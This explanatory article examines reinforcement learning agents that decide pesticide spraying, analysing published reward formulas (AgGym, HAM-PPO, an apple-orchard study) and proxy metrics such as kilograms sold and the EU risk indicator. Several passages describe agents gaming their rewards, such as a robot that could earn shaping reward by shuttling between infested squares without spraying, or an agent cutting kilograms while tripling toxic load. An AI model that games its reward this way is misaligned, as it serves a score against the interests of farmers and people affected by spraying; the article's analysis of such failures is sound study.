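# Reward and safety failures when a reinforcement learning agent controls pesticide spraying

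## How a spraying decision becomes a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring the largest total reward. A few researchers now use this method to decide where and when to spray pesticide, and how much. The reward has to represent what people want from spraying, which is a healthy crop, safe food and little harm outside the field. If it represents these goals poorly, an agent can score very well and still spray heavily where no pesticide was needed, or leave an outbreak untreated.

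A robot driving along crop rows reaches a square of ground that may be infested, and it must either spray or move on. *Optimizing Navigation And Chemical Application in Precision Agriculture With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Khosravi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) models this decision in a computer simulation. The *state* is the situation the agent, here the robot, faces. It includes a map of which squares are healthy and which have a mild, moderate or severe infection, the robot's position, and records of the squares it has visited and sprayed. An *action* is a move the robot can make. It can drive in any of four directions, or stop to inspect a square closely and then spray or hold off. The *reward* is the number the robot receives after each action, in this case roughly the value of the yield saved minus the price of the chemical. The *policy* is the rule that links each state to an action,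 and it is the part that training changes.

If only the next reward mattered, the robot could spray wherever the yield saved was worth more than the chemical. But the simulated run ends when the battery is empty, and inspecting a square uses much more power than driving past it. Treating a mildly infected square now may mean never reaching a severely infected one. The agent's target is therefore the *return*, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

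G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The weight γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later. A reward delayed by 100 steps keeps about 37% of its value at γ = 0.99, but less than 0.003% at γ = 0.9. Even at γ = 0.99, an agent that makes one decision a day gives a weed problem that appears a year later under 3% of its full weight. These figures are calculated from the formula, not observed in a field, but they show how a designer can unintentionally make an agent give almost no weight to a future harm.

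The agent trains by running through the simulated field many times. Khosravi and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, a common method that compares the return after an action with the average return from the same state. It makes better-than-average actions more likely and limits how far the policy can shift in one update, but no step checks the reward itself.

The robot also cannot observe the full state. Before it reaches a square, it has at best a rough estimate of the infection there, perhaps from a drone's photographs, which makes the problem *partially observable*. Khosravi and colleagues give the policy a map of the estimated infection and correct each square when the robot reaches it. They assume that the infection does not spread while the robot works and that the robot measures the infection in its current square without error. Real cameras misread plants even at close range,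 so the simulated agent has an easier decision than a robot in a field would.

### Settings, routes and seasons

An agent can control the settings of the sprayer, the route it takes, or the schedule of a whole season.

When it controls only the settings, somebody has already decided to treat the field, and the agent picks the flow, speed, height and droplet size. These interact. Vu and Liu (2026), in *Context-Aware Adaptive Pesticide Spraying for Agricultural Robots under Changing Weather and Terrain*, describe a ground robot that slowed from an average of 0.93 to 0.55 metres per second as the wind rose from 2.3 to 3.5 metres per second. Its flow stayed between about 2.7 and 3.0 litres a minute. By simple division, each metre of row received at least half as much liquid again in the stronger wind, though the flow rate alone would suggest that the dose had barely changed. (This robot does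 not use reinforcement learning. It takes its settings from a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text together.)

*Adaptive spraying decision system for plant protection unmanned aerial vehicle* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to recommend spray settings to a drone operator. It bases its recommendations on the weather, the age of the wheat and its leaf area index (the area of leaf above each square metre of ground). The system learned from 3,840 sets of measurements from earlier test spraying. It aims for a calculated amount of liquid on the leaves, and the calculation does not include whether any pests die. The system also cannot advise against treating the field.

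Khosravi's robot makes decisions about routes and targets. The review *Advancing Site-Specific Disease and Pest Management in Precision Agriculture* (Rai, Bovd and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system, also simulated, by Farid, Roshanian and Mouhoub (2025). In that system, one agent plans paths for several drones, another shifts each drone to counter the wind, and ground robots take over in the narrow parts of the field.

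Over a season, a grower must decide which product to use, at what dose and in which week. Rai and colleagues summarise work by Siddique, Hau and colleagues (2019) on part of this problem, in which an orchard manager with noisy pest counts must decide at each time step whether to spray. The method searches for a policy that should still work well when the data leave the pest's behaviour uncertain.

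Feedback is much slower at each level than at the one before. Water-sensitive paper among the leaves shows where the droplets landed as soon as someone collects it. A harvest comes only once or twice a year, so an agent that learned schedules on a real farm would get a few dozen attempts in a farmer's working life, and it has to learn from something else. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes simulated, historical and real-world experience. A simulation allows millions of attempts, but it is only as good as its model of the pest. Historical records come from real fields, but they contain no outcomes for policies that nobody tried. If every farmer in the data sprayed at the first aphid, the data cannot show what would have happened if they had waited. Rai and colleagues warn that learning by trial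 and error in a real field risks lost crops, excess chemical and damaged equipment.

### What a treatment is for

Pesticides include herbicides, which kill weeds, insecticides, which kill insects, and fungicides, which kill fungi or stop them growing. Too low a dose of any of them leaves survivors. Too high a dose wastes money, adds residue and can injure the crop, often while killing few additional pests.

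Timing matters as much. Small weeds die at doses that large ones survive, and many insecticides work best on young larvae. Many fungicides protect healthy leaves but do not cure infected ones, so growers apply them before symptoms appear. A drone spraying at that stage has no disease severity to measure, so Hao and colleagues used leaf area to guide the dose instead.

The presence of a pest is not in itself a reason to spray, because a few aphids may do less damage than the treatment costs. Agronomists therefore work with an *economic threshold*, the pest density at which treatment pays for itself. In its simplest form:

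threshold = C / (V × D × K)

C is the cost of treating a hectare and V the price of a tonne of crop. D is the yield, in tonnes per hectare, that each additional pest per plant destroys, and K is the share of that loss which the treatment prevents. With invented figures of $30, $200, 0.05 and 0.9, the threshold is about 3.3 pests per plant. If the crop price halves, it doubles to 6.7, with no change in the pest or the chemical. (Stricter usage calls this figure the economic injury level and puts the threshold for action somewhat lower, so that the treatment has time to work.)

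The threshold is calculated for one farm in one season, so it omits effects on a neighbour's beehives and on next year's weeds. A reward that uses the same terms omits them too.

### When the reward and the aim come apart

The *true objective* is what the people responsible for a field want from spraying, including effects that nobody measures. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in its place, such as leaf greenness, kilograms of pesticide or droplets per square centimetre. Practical rewards consist largely of proxies because an agent can only learn from numbers. The important questions are how far these proxies depart from the objective and in which situations.

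*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward as written and the true objective. The reward in Khosravi's simulation has terms for yield, the price of pesticide and wasted journeys, but none for drift (spray carried by the air beyond its target), residue on food, or resistance (a pest's inherited ability to survive the chemical). This observation comes from reading the formula and does not show that the simulated robot caused any of these harms.

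In *reward hacking*, or reward gaming, an agent raises its reward while failing or damaging the true objective. Suppose a reward counted every treatment of an infected square, including repeat treatments. An agent could find one infected square, spray it until the tank was empty, and outscore an agent that treated infected squares across the field. This example is invented, but Khosravi and colleagues include the record of sprayed squares in the state partly so that the robot can avoid redundant actions.

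A misspecified reward does not always lead to reward hacking. Leaving spray drift out of the reward may do no harm on a still day, and a badly trained agent may never learn to exploit the omission. In the second case, more training can make the spraying worse while the score improves.

*Overspraying* means applying more pesticide, more often or over more area than the true objective warrants. *Underspraying* means applying too little, too late or to too small an area. Both errors can occur in a single pass over a field. The total volume sprayed is not enough to identify either one, because a severe outbreak may need a heavy application, and a machine that halves its chemical use may have skipped plants that needed treatment.

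A farmer who finds a healthy square soaked in insecticide can't tell the cause just by looking at it. The camera may have read the square correctly, and the agent sprayed because its reward was higher for spraying. Or the camera may have mistaken healthy leaves for infested ones, so a sound policy acted on bad information. Khosravi and colleagues note that such false detections already cause overspraying in camera-guided machines, and that missed detections cause underspraying. A third possibility is that the agent chose to move on but a valve stuck open.

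Changing the reward will not fix a stuck valve, so the cause of the error should be identified first. Comparing the command to the valve with the measured flow reveals a mechanical fault. Replaying the decision in simulation with the correct infection map reveals a sensing error. If the agent still sprays the healthy square, the likely cause is the reward, or training that stopped too early. These causes are sometimes hard to separate because sensing and reward interact. Camera-based detection is always uncertain, and how readily an agent sprays a doubtful square depends on how heavily its reward penalizes a missed infestation relative to a wasted spray. The same camera can therefore lead to much more spraying under one reward than under another.

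### What sprays fields in 2026

Very little of this research has reached a farm. Rai and colleagues describe learning-based approaches to smart spraying as "still in their infancy". The route-planning agents of Khosravi and of Farid worked in simulated fields, and the review mentions no field trial of the orchard method. Hao's system, the exception, guided a drone over one parcel of wheat in April 2021 while a human operator kept the controls. It used 14% less spray than the usual settings, with similar control of mites.

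Research on machine vision for farms is far more plentiful, but much of it is also some way from use on farms. *YOLO-Based Vision Perception and Automation for Agricultural Robots* (Ping, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 137 agricultural studies of YOLO, a popular family of object-detection programs, and found that most had stopped at validating the algorithm.

Newer field robots are not necessarily moving towards reinforcement learning either. Vu and Liu tested a robot in a woodland plot and a mango farm, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash choosing speed and flow from images, weather data and written instructions. For spraying decisions, the instructions set the goal in place of a reward, and they can be wrong, as a reward can.

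Commercial sprayers work on a much larger scale. The best-known is See & Spray, from the American machinery maker John Deere. According to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Uses Machine Vision and Machine Learning to Automate Agriculture*, it has 36 cameras on a 120-foot boom and a neural network trained on millions of images to tell weeds from crops or bare ground. When the network detects a weed, the software opens the nozzle above it. In a cornfield, the machine classifies what it sees as corn or not corn, according to Messenger News' *John Deere* (2025).

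According to John Deere's own figures (2025), farmers used See & Spray on more than five million acres in 2025 and cut their use of non-residual herbicide (the kind that kills standing weeds but does not stay active in the soil) by nearly half. *Inside John Deere’s tech innovation strategy* (Daily, 2026) reports that adoption grew again in 2026. A smaller competitor, the ARA sprayer from Ecorobotix, had hundreds of units at work in 17 countries by September 2025, according to a company figure in FAO's *Ara Field Sprayer*.

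Some of these machines now do more than spot weeds, but people still write the rules for spraying. The second generation of See & Spray can apply fungicide at a higher rate where living plant growth is dense and a lower rate where it is thin. AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026) adds that a farmer can reverse the rule to feed weak patches with nutrients. Another system, Ecopatch, comes closer to an economic threshold. Vision Systems Design's *Precision Agriculture* describes its hard-coded comparison of costs and benefits, which takes weed density into account.

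None of these products appears to learn by reinforcement. Montana State University's *Precision Spot Spraying Technology* lists systems from John Deere, Trimble, WEED-IT, Carbon Bee, Ecorobotix and CNH, and describes most of them as combining cameras with machine learning. Neither that list nor the accounts of See & Spray and Ecopatch mention reinforcement learning. Manufacturers do not publish all their software, so this is only weak evidence that they don't use it. But the machines as described don't need it, because they are corrected by people who label images and receive no reward for opening a nozzle or keeping it shut. Such a sprayer cannot hack a reward because it has none, though it can still apply too much if it misidentifies a plant or its rule sets the rate too high.

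John Deere charges for See & Spray by the acres that the machine leaves unsprayed, at $5 per acre in a growing crop, so the company already has to measure the saving. If a manufacturer ever trained an agent, it could easily use that measurement as the reward.

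## What spraying rewards count, and how that produces overspraying

Few research teams have published a spraying reward in enough detail to check. Two closely related papers from Iowa State University do, and both define the reward purely in money, as the value of crop saved or lost minus the price of the chemical. Because pesticide is cheap compared with the crop it protects, such a reward favors spraying whenever the agent is in doubt. The agent can therefore overspray without exploiting a loophole.

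### AgGym: lost yield plus the chemical bill

Khosravi, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AgGym*, describe a simulated field for training agents to manage pests and diseases. The field is a grid of squares, each healthy, infected or degraded. Infected squares can infect their neighbours, and degraded squares have lost yield that no chemical can bring back. A simulated season lasts 115 days, and the infection starts between day 44 and day 55. The agent sees the status of every square and chooses between no spray and a chemical of low, medium or high effectiveness. Its reward is

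r = −(L × Y × P) − (N × C × U)

L is the fraction of yield lost, Y is the yield a square could attain, and P is the price of a bushel. N is the number of infected squares, C is the relative cost of the chosen chemical, and U is the unit price of pesticide. Both terms are losses, so the best possible score is zero.

Because N counts only infected squares, an order to spray a healthy field costs nothing. This does no harm inside the simulator, where spray reaches infected squares only. But it also means the agent has no reason to learn restraint while the field is healthy. If someone connected the same policy to a machine that treats the whole field on command, it might spray for weeks before the first pest arrived. (This is a reading of the formula, not observed behaviour.)

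Khosravi, Carroll and colleagues compared their best agent with records from fungicide trials on seven Iowa soybean farms. At Ames in 2018, treating the whole field cost $2.14 an acre, and the crop still lost 18% of its yield. In simulation, the agent spent $0.17 an acre, treated 4.22% of the field and lost no yield. On the other six farms, it also lost no yield and never treated more than 15% of a field.

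These savings depend on the paper's stated assumptions that the agent detects every infection perfectly and that the spray lands exactly where it should. The savings also come from comparing a simulated agent with growers in real field trials. The growers sprayed at one fixed growth stage, when pods begin to form, while the agent could respond as soon as an infection appeared. A grower with a perfect map of the disease would presumably have done better too. The simulator is a moderate match for real fields. Its predictions of yield loss in untreated plots had an R² of 0.58, meaning they accounted for a little over half of the variation between plots. The fit was better for treated plots, at 0.78 to 0.96.

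On all seven farms, the agent's treatment cost about 1.9 times as much per treated acre as the conventional treatment. More expensive products or repeat treatments could explain this. The whole saving therefore came from leaving some ground untreated, which the agent could do safely because it knew for certain which squares were healthy.

The agent in this comparison was trained with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which scored highest of the three methods the team tried on the same reward. TRPO averaged about −13, DDQN about −170, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) about −399. Khosravi, Carroll and colleagues write that the PPO agent sprayed frequently, "often without adequate justification". The extra treatments lowered the agent's score, so this overspraying was not reward hacking. The more likely cause is poor training, since a better-trained agent with the same reward sprayed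 much less.

### HAM-PPO: paid to find and treat

The robot that drives along crop rows and stops at suspect squares has a more elaborate reward, with five terms. It comes from a preprint by Khosravi and colleagues, who call their method HAM-PPO (hierarchical action masking proximal policy optimisation). In the table below, V is the value of the crop on a square and c is the price of the pesticide to treat it. The fraction of the yield still recoverable, η, falls from nearly 1 for a new infection to nearly 0 for an old one. Severity, s, runs from 0 to 1, and q is the probability that the robot will spray next.

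| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Drives onto an infested square | η × V × q |
| Drives back onto a healthy square | −5 |
| Stops at an infested square and sprays | η × V − c |
| Stops at an infested square and holds off | −(1 − η) × s × V |
| Sprays a healthy square | −c |

(A sign in the preprint's formula for η differs from the one in AgGym. Taken literally, with AgGym's midpoint of six days, it would write off a square on the day of infection. That looks like a misprint, so the table assumes AgGym's curve.)

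The last row matters most for overspraying. Soaking a healthy square costs the robot the price of the chemical and nothing more.

Khosravi and colleagues describe the penalty for holding off as the yield loss that spraying could have prevented, but 1 − η measures yield that has already been lost. Subtracting one row of the table from the other shows that, at an infested square, the reward for spraying exceeds the reward for holding off by V × [η + (1 − η) × s] − c. At full severity this difference is V − c however old the infection is, so a robot that has stopped at the square has as much incentive to spray a dead crop as one that could still recover. Spraying the dead crop would not protect neighbouring squares either, because the simulated infection does not spread while the robot works. A well-trained robot might avoid the problem by driving past, since the penalty applies only after it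 stops.

Khosravi and colleagues tested the policy on a field of 10 by 10 squares. With 20 to 30% of the squares infested, the battery lasted 230 time steps. Each move took one step and each stop took five. The ranges below cover four scenarios that differ in where the infection began and how randomly it spread.

| Policy | Yield recovered | Pesticide cost per acre |
|---|---|---|
| Learned route, learned spraying | 76–84% | $0.84–1.17 |
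| Fixed route, learned spraying | 72–77% | $0.84–1.23 |
| Fixed route, camera-triggered spraying | 55–68% | $0.60–0.81 |
| Fixed route, every square sprayed | 48–62% | $1.30 |
| Random actions | 1–8% | $0.54–0.57 |

"Yield recovered" is the share of initially infested squares that the robot sprayed and that then recovered, rather than a harvest weight. A mildly infested square counts as much as a severely infested one, and spraying healthy squares does not lower the figure. The only sign of overspraying in these results is the pesticide cost.

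By that measure, the learned policy used less chemical than spraying every square, but more than the camera-triggered sprayer in all four scenarios. Rai and colleagues describe what appears to be this simulation as improving yield protection while reducing unnecessary spraying, which is fair only in comparison with spraying every square. Much of the extra chemical may have gone on infested squares that the camera-triggered sprayer missed, so it was not necessarily wasted.

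The rival policies also had handicaps. Each stop took five steps and the battery lasted 230, so the "whole-field" sprayer could treat at most 46 of the field's 100 squares, a limit that a tractor with a boom does not have. The camera-triggered sprayer had a 15% chance of misreading each square, whereas the learned policy received the true infection level on arrival.

With 30 to 40% of the field infested, the fixed route with learned spraying did slightly better than the learned policy in two of the four scenarios, which suggests that the spraying rule contributed more than the choice of route. When Khosravi and colleagues took a policy tuned on lightly infested fields and ran it where 80 to 97% of squares were infested, it recovered 50%, against 87% for spraying everything. In that part of the paper, spraying everything recovers only 28% when 20 to 30% of the field is infested, far below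 the 48 to 62% in the main results for the same infestation and battery. This difference is unexplained, so the ranking of the policies is probably more reliable than the exact margins.

### What neither formula contains

Neither AgGym's reward nor HAM-PPO's has a term for drift, residues on food, resistance, or the predatory insects that a treatment kills along with the pest.

The teams knew about several of these problems. Khosravi and colleagues open the HAM-PPO paper by discussing drift, farm workers' health and the need to tell pests from beneficial insects. The AgGym paper mentions pre-harvest intervals, the legal waiting times between last spraying and harvest. But an agent learns from the reward and the simulator, and neither of them includes these problems.

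Accounting for drift, residues or resistance would require changing the simulator as well as the reward formula. In AgGym the spray always lands on the infected square, so a drift penalty would always be zero unless the designer also added a model of wind and droplets. A limit on residues would need a model of how fast the chemical breaks down on the plant, and accounting for resistance would need a simulation that runs for many seasons. The simulator already includes yield and chemical prices, which is probably one reason they make up the reward.

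Pollution is easier to include in rewards for fertiliser use, because standard crop models already track nitrogen through the soil. The reward in *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection* (2026), for example, values maize at $0.158 a kilogram and subtracts the costs of nitrogen and irrigation water, along with a penalty for nitrate that leaches out of the field.

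### How sure must an agent be before it sprays?

The missing terms matter most when the agent is unsure whether a pest is present. Suppose a robot faces a square that is infested with probability p. The crop there is worth V, an untreated infestation destroys all of it, and a treatment costs c and always works. If the robot sprays, it keeps a crop worth V and pays c. If it holds off, it keeps V only when the square is healthy, which is worth (1 − p)V on average. Spraying earns more when

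V − c > (1 − p)V, which simplifies to p > c/V.

The ratio c/V is the *break-even probability*. It works like agronomists' economic threshold, but it is a chance of infestation rather than a number of pests per plant.

If V = 50 and c = 1, the break-even probability is 1/50, or 2%, so an agent that maximises this reward sprays a square even when it is 97% sure the square is healthy. These figures are invented, but their ratio is close to that in one of HAM-PPO's results, where the robot recovered yield worth $51 and spent $1.14 an acre on pesticide (the units may not match exactly).

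Suppose each treatment also does harm worth d = 9 outside the field, for example through drift or dead bees. The people responsible for the field would then want to spray only when p exceeds (c + d)/V = 10/50, or 20%. When p is between 2% and 20%, the agent sprays even though they would prefer it didn't.

A moderately good camera puts much of a field in that range. Suppose 25 of 100 squares are infested and the camera misreads 15% of squares, the error rate that Khosravi and colleagues gave their camera-triggered sprayer. On average, the camera flags 32.5 squares as infested, and 21.25 of them are, so a flagged square has a 65% chance of infestation. It marks the other 67.5 as healthy, but 3.75 of them are infested, a 5.6% chance for each square. Both chances are above 2%, so an agent with the narrow reward does best by ignoring the camera and spraying the whole field.

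| Policy | Squares sprayed | Chemical and lost crop | With outside harm added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray where the camera sees a pest | 32.5 | 220 | 512.5 |
| Spray everything | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

The reward penalizes spraying everything less than half as much as following the camera, but spraying everything causes nearly twice the total loss when the harm that the reward leaves out is included.

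The HAM-PPO paper does not report any of this. Its robot learns the infection level on arrival, so p is always 0 or 1 before it decides whether to spray, and thresholds of 2% and 20% lead to the same choice. The AgGym agent also observes infections perfectly. Neither study could have revealed the problem, because when the agent knows whether each square is infected, a reward that omits outside harm can produce the same spraying as one that includes it.

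HAM-PPO's formula would still give the same 2% if the robot were unsure. Its rewards for spraying and not spraying make the break-even probability exactly c/V for a new infection or one at full severity. The battery would not limit spraying, because a stop takes five time steps whether or not the robot sprays.

Assuming total loss makes spraying look more worthwhile than it usually is. Khosravi, Carroll and colleagues cite average crop losses of 10 to 30% worldwide from pests and diseases. If an infestation takes 30% of the crop, a treatment can save at most 15, so the agent's threshold rises to 1/15, or about 7%, and the threshold that includes outside harm rises to 10/15, or 67%. If the infestation takes only 10%, a treatment saves 5, while its cost and outside harm total 10, so no probability of infestation would justify it. The agent would still spray when that probability was above 20%.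 A less destructive pest makes the agent spray less, but it widens the range of probabilities in which the agent sprays against the interests of the people it works for.

### An orchard where spraying was free

If c is zero, the break-even probability is also zero, so the slightest suspicion justifies spraying. Siddique, Hau and colleagues found this in a simulated apple orchard in *Robust Pest Management Using Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

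The pest was the codling moth, which can destroy up to 95% of a season's apples if nobody controls it. The grower decides each week whether to spray and learns the yield only at the end of the season. Siddique and colleagues compared threshold policies, which spray whenever the pest level passes a set value. A threshold at the bottom of the scale means spraying every week.

The moths' growth rate was uncertain, so the team drew many plausible values from a Bayesian model, which combines prior knowledge with data. They calculated how each threshold would perform in the best case, the worst case and on average. They also looked for the *robust* policy, the one whose worst case is least bad. Every objective favoured always spraying.

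The optimisation had worked correctly. More spraying meant fewer moths, fewer moths meant better apples, and the reward included no cost for spraying. Siddique and colleagues recognised the result as unrealistic and named two omissions: frequent spraying could damage the soil or the trees, and killing a moth inside an apple does not repair the apple. They therefore added a cost for each spraying and a permanent financial penalty for infested fruit. They tried a range of values for both because they did not know the true amounts.

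With the two costs in place, the policies that maximised the average return and the worst-case return became "totally different". This may be partly because a cost of spraying is a reason to wait, while irreversible damage is a reason to act before the moths reach the fruit. Which reason is stronger depends on numbers that nobody had measured. The robust policy does not necessarily spray less. A cautious grower sprays early if the worst case is a ruined crop, but holds back if it is damaged soil.

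Uncertainty about the moth made no difference to the first recommendation, so better pest counts would not have corrected it. Adding the missing costs did change it. This is the clearest example in the pesticide literature of a reward producing overspraying, although it is a two-page study of a simulated orchard. The mistake was also unusually easy to spot, because spraying every week looks absurd to anyone who grows apples. A policy that sprayed in twelve weeks when eight would do might have passed as sensible.

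Later descriptions of the study can omit this history. Rai and colleagues write that the agent essentially learns an optimal strategy for when to spray or hold off, maximising long-term orchard health and yield. The original study does not measure long-term orchard health, and its first optimal strategy never held off spraying.

### Paying a robot to visit infested squares

An agent can also go wrong because of a *shaping reward*, which is a reward the designer adds to help the agent learn. HAM-PPO's reward for driving onto an infested square is a shaping reward, since arriving there does not save any crop. Shaping rewards guide the agent toward the real reward early in training, which helps when a robot moving at random would rarely find an infested square and treat it.

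Shaping rewards have a well-known failure. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal and gave it extra reward for progress. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

The formula in the HAM-PPO preprint gives the spraying robot a reward of η × V × q for visiting an infested square, with no explicit limit of one reward per square. The penalty of 5 for returning to a square applies only to healthy squares. Whether this robot, too, could collect the same reward repeatedly depends on what q means.

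If q is the full probability that the robot's next action is to spray, going back and forth earns nothing extra. A robot that sprays with probability q on each arrival needs 1/q arrivals on average before it sprays. Each arrival pays η × V × q, so the expected total is η × V, whatever the value of q. (This assumes that the payments stop once the robot has treated the square.)

But HAM-PPO chooses its actions in two stages. It first decides whether to drive on or stop, and it decides whether to spray only if it stops. The preprint's definition of q can also be read as covering only the second decision, in which case a robot could keep q close to 1 without ever stopping. By shuttling between two neighbouring infested squares with V = 50 and new infections, it would collect about 50 per move, or 11,500 on a battery that lasts 230 steps, without spraying anything. Finding and treating 25 squares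 once each would earn about 2,475, less than a quarter as much.

The trained robot showed no sign of doing this. It treated most of the infested squares, and the routes that Khosravi and colleagues plotted lead from one infested patch to another. Their code may reward only the first visit, or the action mask, a filter that removes forbidden moves, may prevent the robot from reversing mid-row. Still, the printed formula can be read as allowing the loophole, and anyone who reuses the formula should close it.

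Khosravi and colleagues chose the penalty of 5 by manual tuning. In the running example, where the penalty for using pesticide is 1, this means the agent loses five times as much reward for driving over a healthy square a second time as for spraying it.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which path an agent prefers. If a robot earns a bonus for its first visit to each square, it might use the last five steps of its battery to collect five bonuses instead of treating one severely infested square.

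*Potential-based shaping* removes both problems. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. Each move from s to a new state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) compares the potential to a landscape laid over the states. The robot receives a payment for climbing and has to give it back on the way down.

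Let Φ be 50 when the robot is on an untreated infested square and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Driving onto the square from healthy ground earns 0.99 × 50 − 0 = 49.5. Driving off without treating it earns 0.99 × 0 − 50 = −50. The −50 arrives one step later, so it is discounted to −49.5 and the round trip earns nothing. Moving back and forth between two infested squares loses 0.5 on each move.

The same cancellation happens on any route. As Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains, the payments along a path of T steps add up to

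γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

and all the potentials in between cancel. Single moves may still earn a positive amount. But in a task that continues indefinitely, the term for the last state shrinks to nothing, which leaves a total that depends only on where the agent started. If every policy receives the same extra total, the ranking of the policies does not change.

A robot's run ends when its battery dies, so the reward needs one more condition. Without it, the robot could hurry to the nearest infested square just before the power ran out and keep the 49.5. Bahrpeyma gives the usual solution, which is to set the potential of every final state to zero. This cancels the early reward when the run ends.

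HAM-PPO's visit reward does not have this form, because nothing is subtracted when the robot leaves and because q changes as the policy learns. A potential that changes during training can still preserve the best policy, provided each move uses the potential as it stood at departure and as it stands on arrival. Other methods convert an ordinary bonus into one meant to preserve the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes several, including one that shrinks the bonus until it no longer affects the policy by the end of training. These methods also have conditions, and a later study found that one early conversion could change the best policy.

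Even perfect shaping preserves only the best policy for the original reward. If that reward leaves out drift and dead bees, the policy won't account for them either. In the running example, potential-based shaping could help an agent learn faster, but the agent would still learn to spray at anything above 2%.

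## Rewarding less pesticide, and how that produces underspraying

A designer who wants to prevent overspraying could reward the agent for the pesticide it saves. In its simplest form, the reward is

r = b × (U₀ − U)

One reward for using less pesticide is b(U₀ − U), where U is the amount the agent uses, U₀ is the amount a conventional sprayer would have used, and b is the reward for each unit saved. The formula has no term for pests or yield, so the reward is always highest at U = 0. An agent trained on it should learn never to spray, even in a severe outbreak.

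The HAM-PPO simulation shows how misleading such a score would be. Khosravi and colleagues compared five policies, and the one that acted at random had the lowest pesticide cost in all eight scenarios. Ranking by pesticide saved would have put it first, yet only 1 to 15% of the infested squares recovered. Its pesticide cost was about half the trained robot's, so most of what it sprayed probably landed on healthy ground, while the infested squares got too little.

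Most designers would also reward yield, which gives the agent a reason to spray unless the penalty on pesticide is so high that no outbreak is worth treating. But the designer still has to choose how to measure pesticide use, and the agent may find ways to lower that measurement without reducing the harm.

Saving pesticide is still a sensible aim. Akaka, García-Gallego and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Support Systems adoption in pesticide management*, cite evidence that software advising farmers when to treat can halve fungicide use. They also note that needless spraying rarely causes immediate trouble, while an unchecked infestation can cause large losses. A reward based only on pesticide savings doesn't count those losses.

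### One treatment, several scores

In this invented example, an agent can choose between two products that control a pest equally well. The old one needs 1,000 grams of active ingredient (the part that kills the pest) per hectare. The new one needs 10 grams, but each gram is 300 times as toxic to wildlife. If the old product has a toxicity of 1 per gram, its toxic load per hectare is 1,000 × 1 = 1,000, and the new product's is 10 × 300 = 3,000.

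| Measure, for one hectare | Old product | New product | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active ingredient | 1,000 g | 10 g | −99% |
| Number of treatments | 1 | 1 | none |
| Area treated | 1 ha | 1 ha | none |
| Toxic load | 1,000 | 3,000 | +200% |

An agent with a reward for saving kilograms would switch to the new product and triple the toxic load.

Something similar has happened on real farms without any learning agent. *Applied pesticide toxicity shifts toward plants and invertebrates, even in GM crops* (Schulz et al., 2021) combined 25 years of American data on pesticide use with laboratory toxicity thresholds. The toxicity of the applied insecticides to pollinators and aquatic invertebrates rose considerably, in sharp contrast to the amount applied. The main causes were neonicotinoids and pyrethroids, insecticides that work at very low doses. Applied toxicity does not measure how much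 of a chemical reaches an animal, so the study does not show that deaths rose in proportion.

Kilograms are a better measure when the agent cannot change products. If a machine carries a single herbicide at a fixed strength, using half as much halves the toxic load. The agent could still cut the dose until some weeds survive, which can favour resistant weeds over time. Governments also rely on kilograms because sales records are available. DW reports that the EU uses sales figures as a proxy because it has no comparable figures for what farmers in each country actually spray.

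If the reward instead counts treatments, an agent can replace two light sprayings with one heavy one, or mix several products in the tank and apply them in a single pass. The *treatment frequency index* prevents both tricks by counting standard doses:

index = sum over all products of (dose applied ÷ standard dose) × (share of the field treated)

A double dose counts as two treatments, and a mixture of three products at full dose counts as three. Low-dose products don't score lower, because the index compares each product with its own standard dose. But the index doesn't account for toxicity, so in the example above it stays at 1 while the toxic load triples. A review by the British research company Fera classes it as a "quantity only" measure.

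Area treated is easy for a machine to record, and it matters for wildlife because unsprayed ground can serve as a refuge. John Deere already charges for See & Spray by the unsprayed acre. An agent could reduce the area treated by spraying half of it at double the dose. It could also skip the edges of an infested patch, where pests are sparse and camera detections are less certain, because missed weeds count as savings just as bare ground does.

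Both rewards for the simulated agents from Iowa measure pesticide use in dollars. If two products worked equally well, an agent would choose the cheaper one, however toxic it was. An advantage of using dollars rather than kilograms or acres is that a government could tax pesticides according to their harm, and the higher prices would carry over into the agent's reward without anyone rewriting the formula.

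A toxicity-weighted load detects the product switch because it multiplies the amount of each product by a hazard score. An agent could then look for products whose scores are low for the wrong reason, for example because nobody has carried out a particular test.

Fera defends such indicators as simple, practical tools, arguing that varied field conditions make it extremely difficult to measure the true impact of pesticides consistently and at reasonable cost. This is a good defence of an indicator that people use to watch a trend, but it is weaker when the indicator becomes a reward, because an agent may try millions of ways to improve it and keep whichever is easiest.

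### The European Union's risk indicator

Governments have used measures like these for years to judge their policies. Those policies didn't involve a learning agent, so this experience is evidence about the measures but not about how an agent would behave.

The EU's main measure is Harmonised Risk Indicator 1 (HRI 1). It multiplies the kilograms sold of each active substance by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 1 for low-risk substances, 8 for standard ones, 16 for "candidates for substitution" (approved substances that regulators want replaced) and 64 for unapproved substances. The total is then scaled so that the average for 2011 to 2013 equals 100.

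About 75% of approved substances are in the standard group, according to the European Environment Agency's *Pesticide sales by categorisation of active substances*, and their hazards vary significantly. If both products in the example belonged to this group, switching would lower HRI 1 from 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 to 8 × 10 = 80. The indicated risk would fall by 99% even though the toxic load had tripled.

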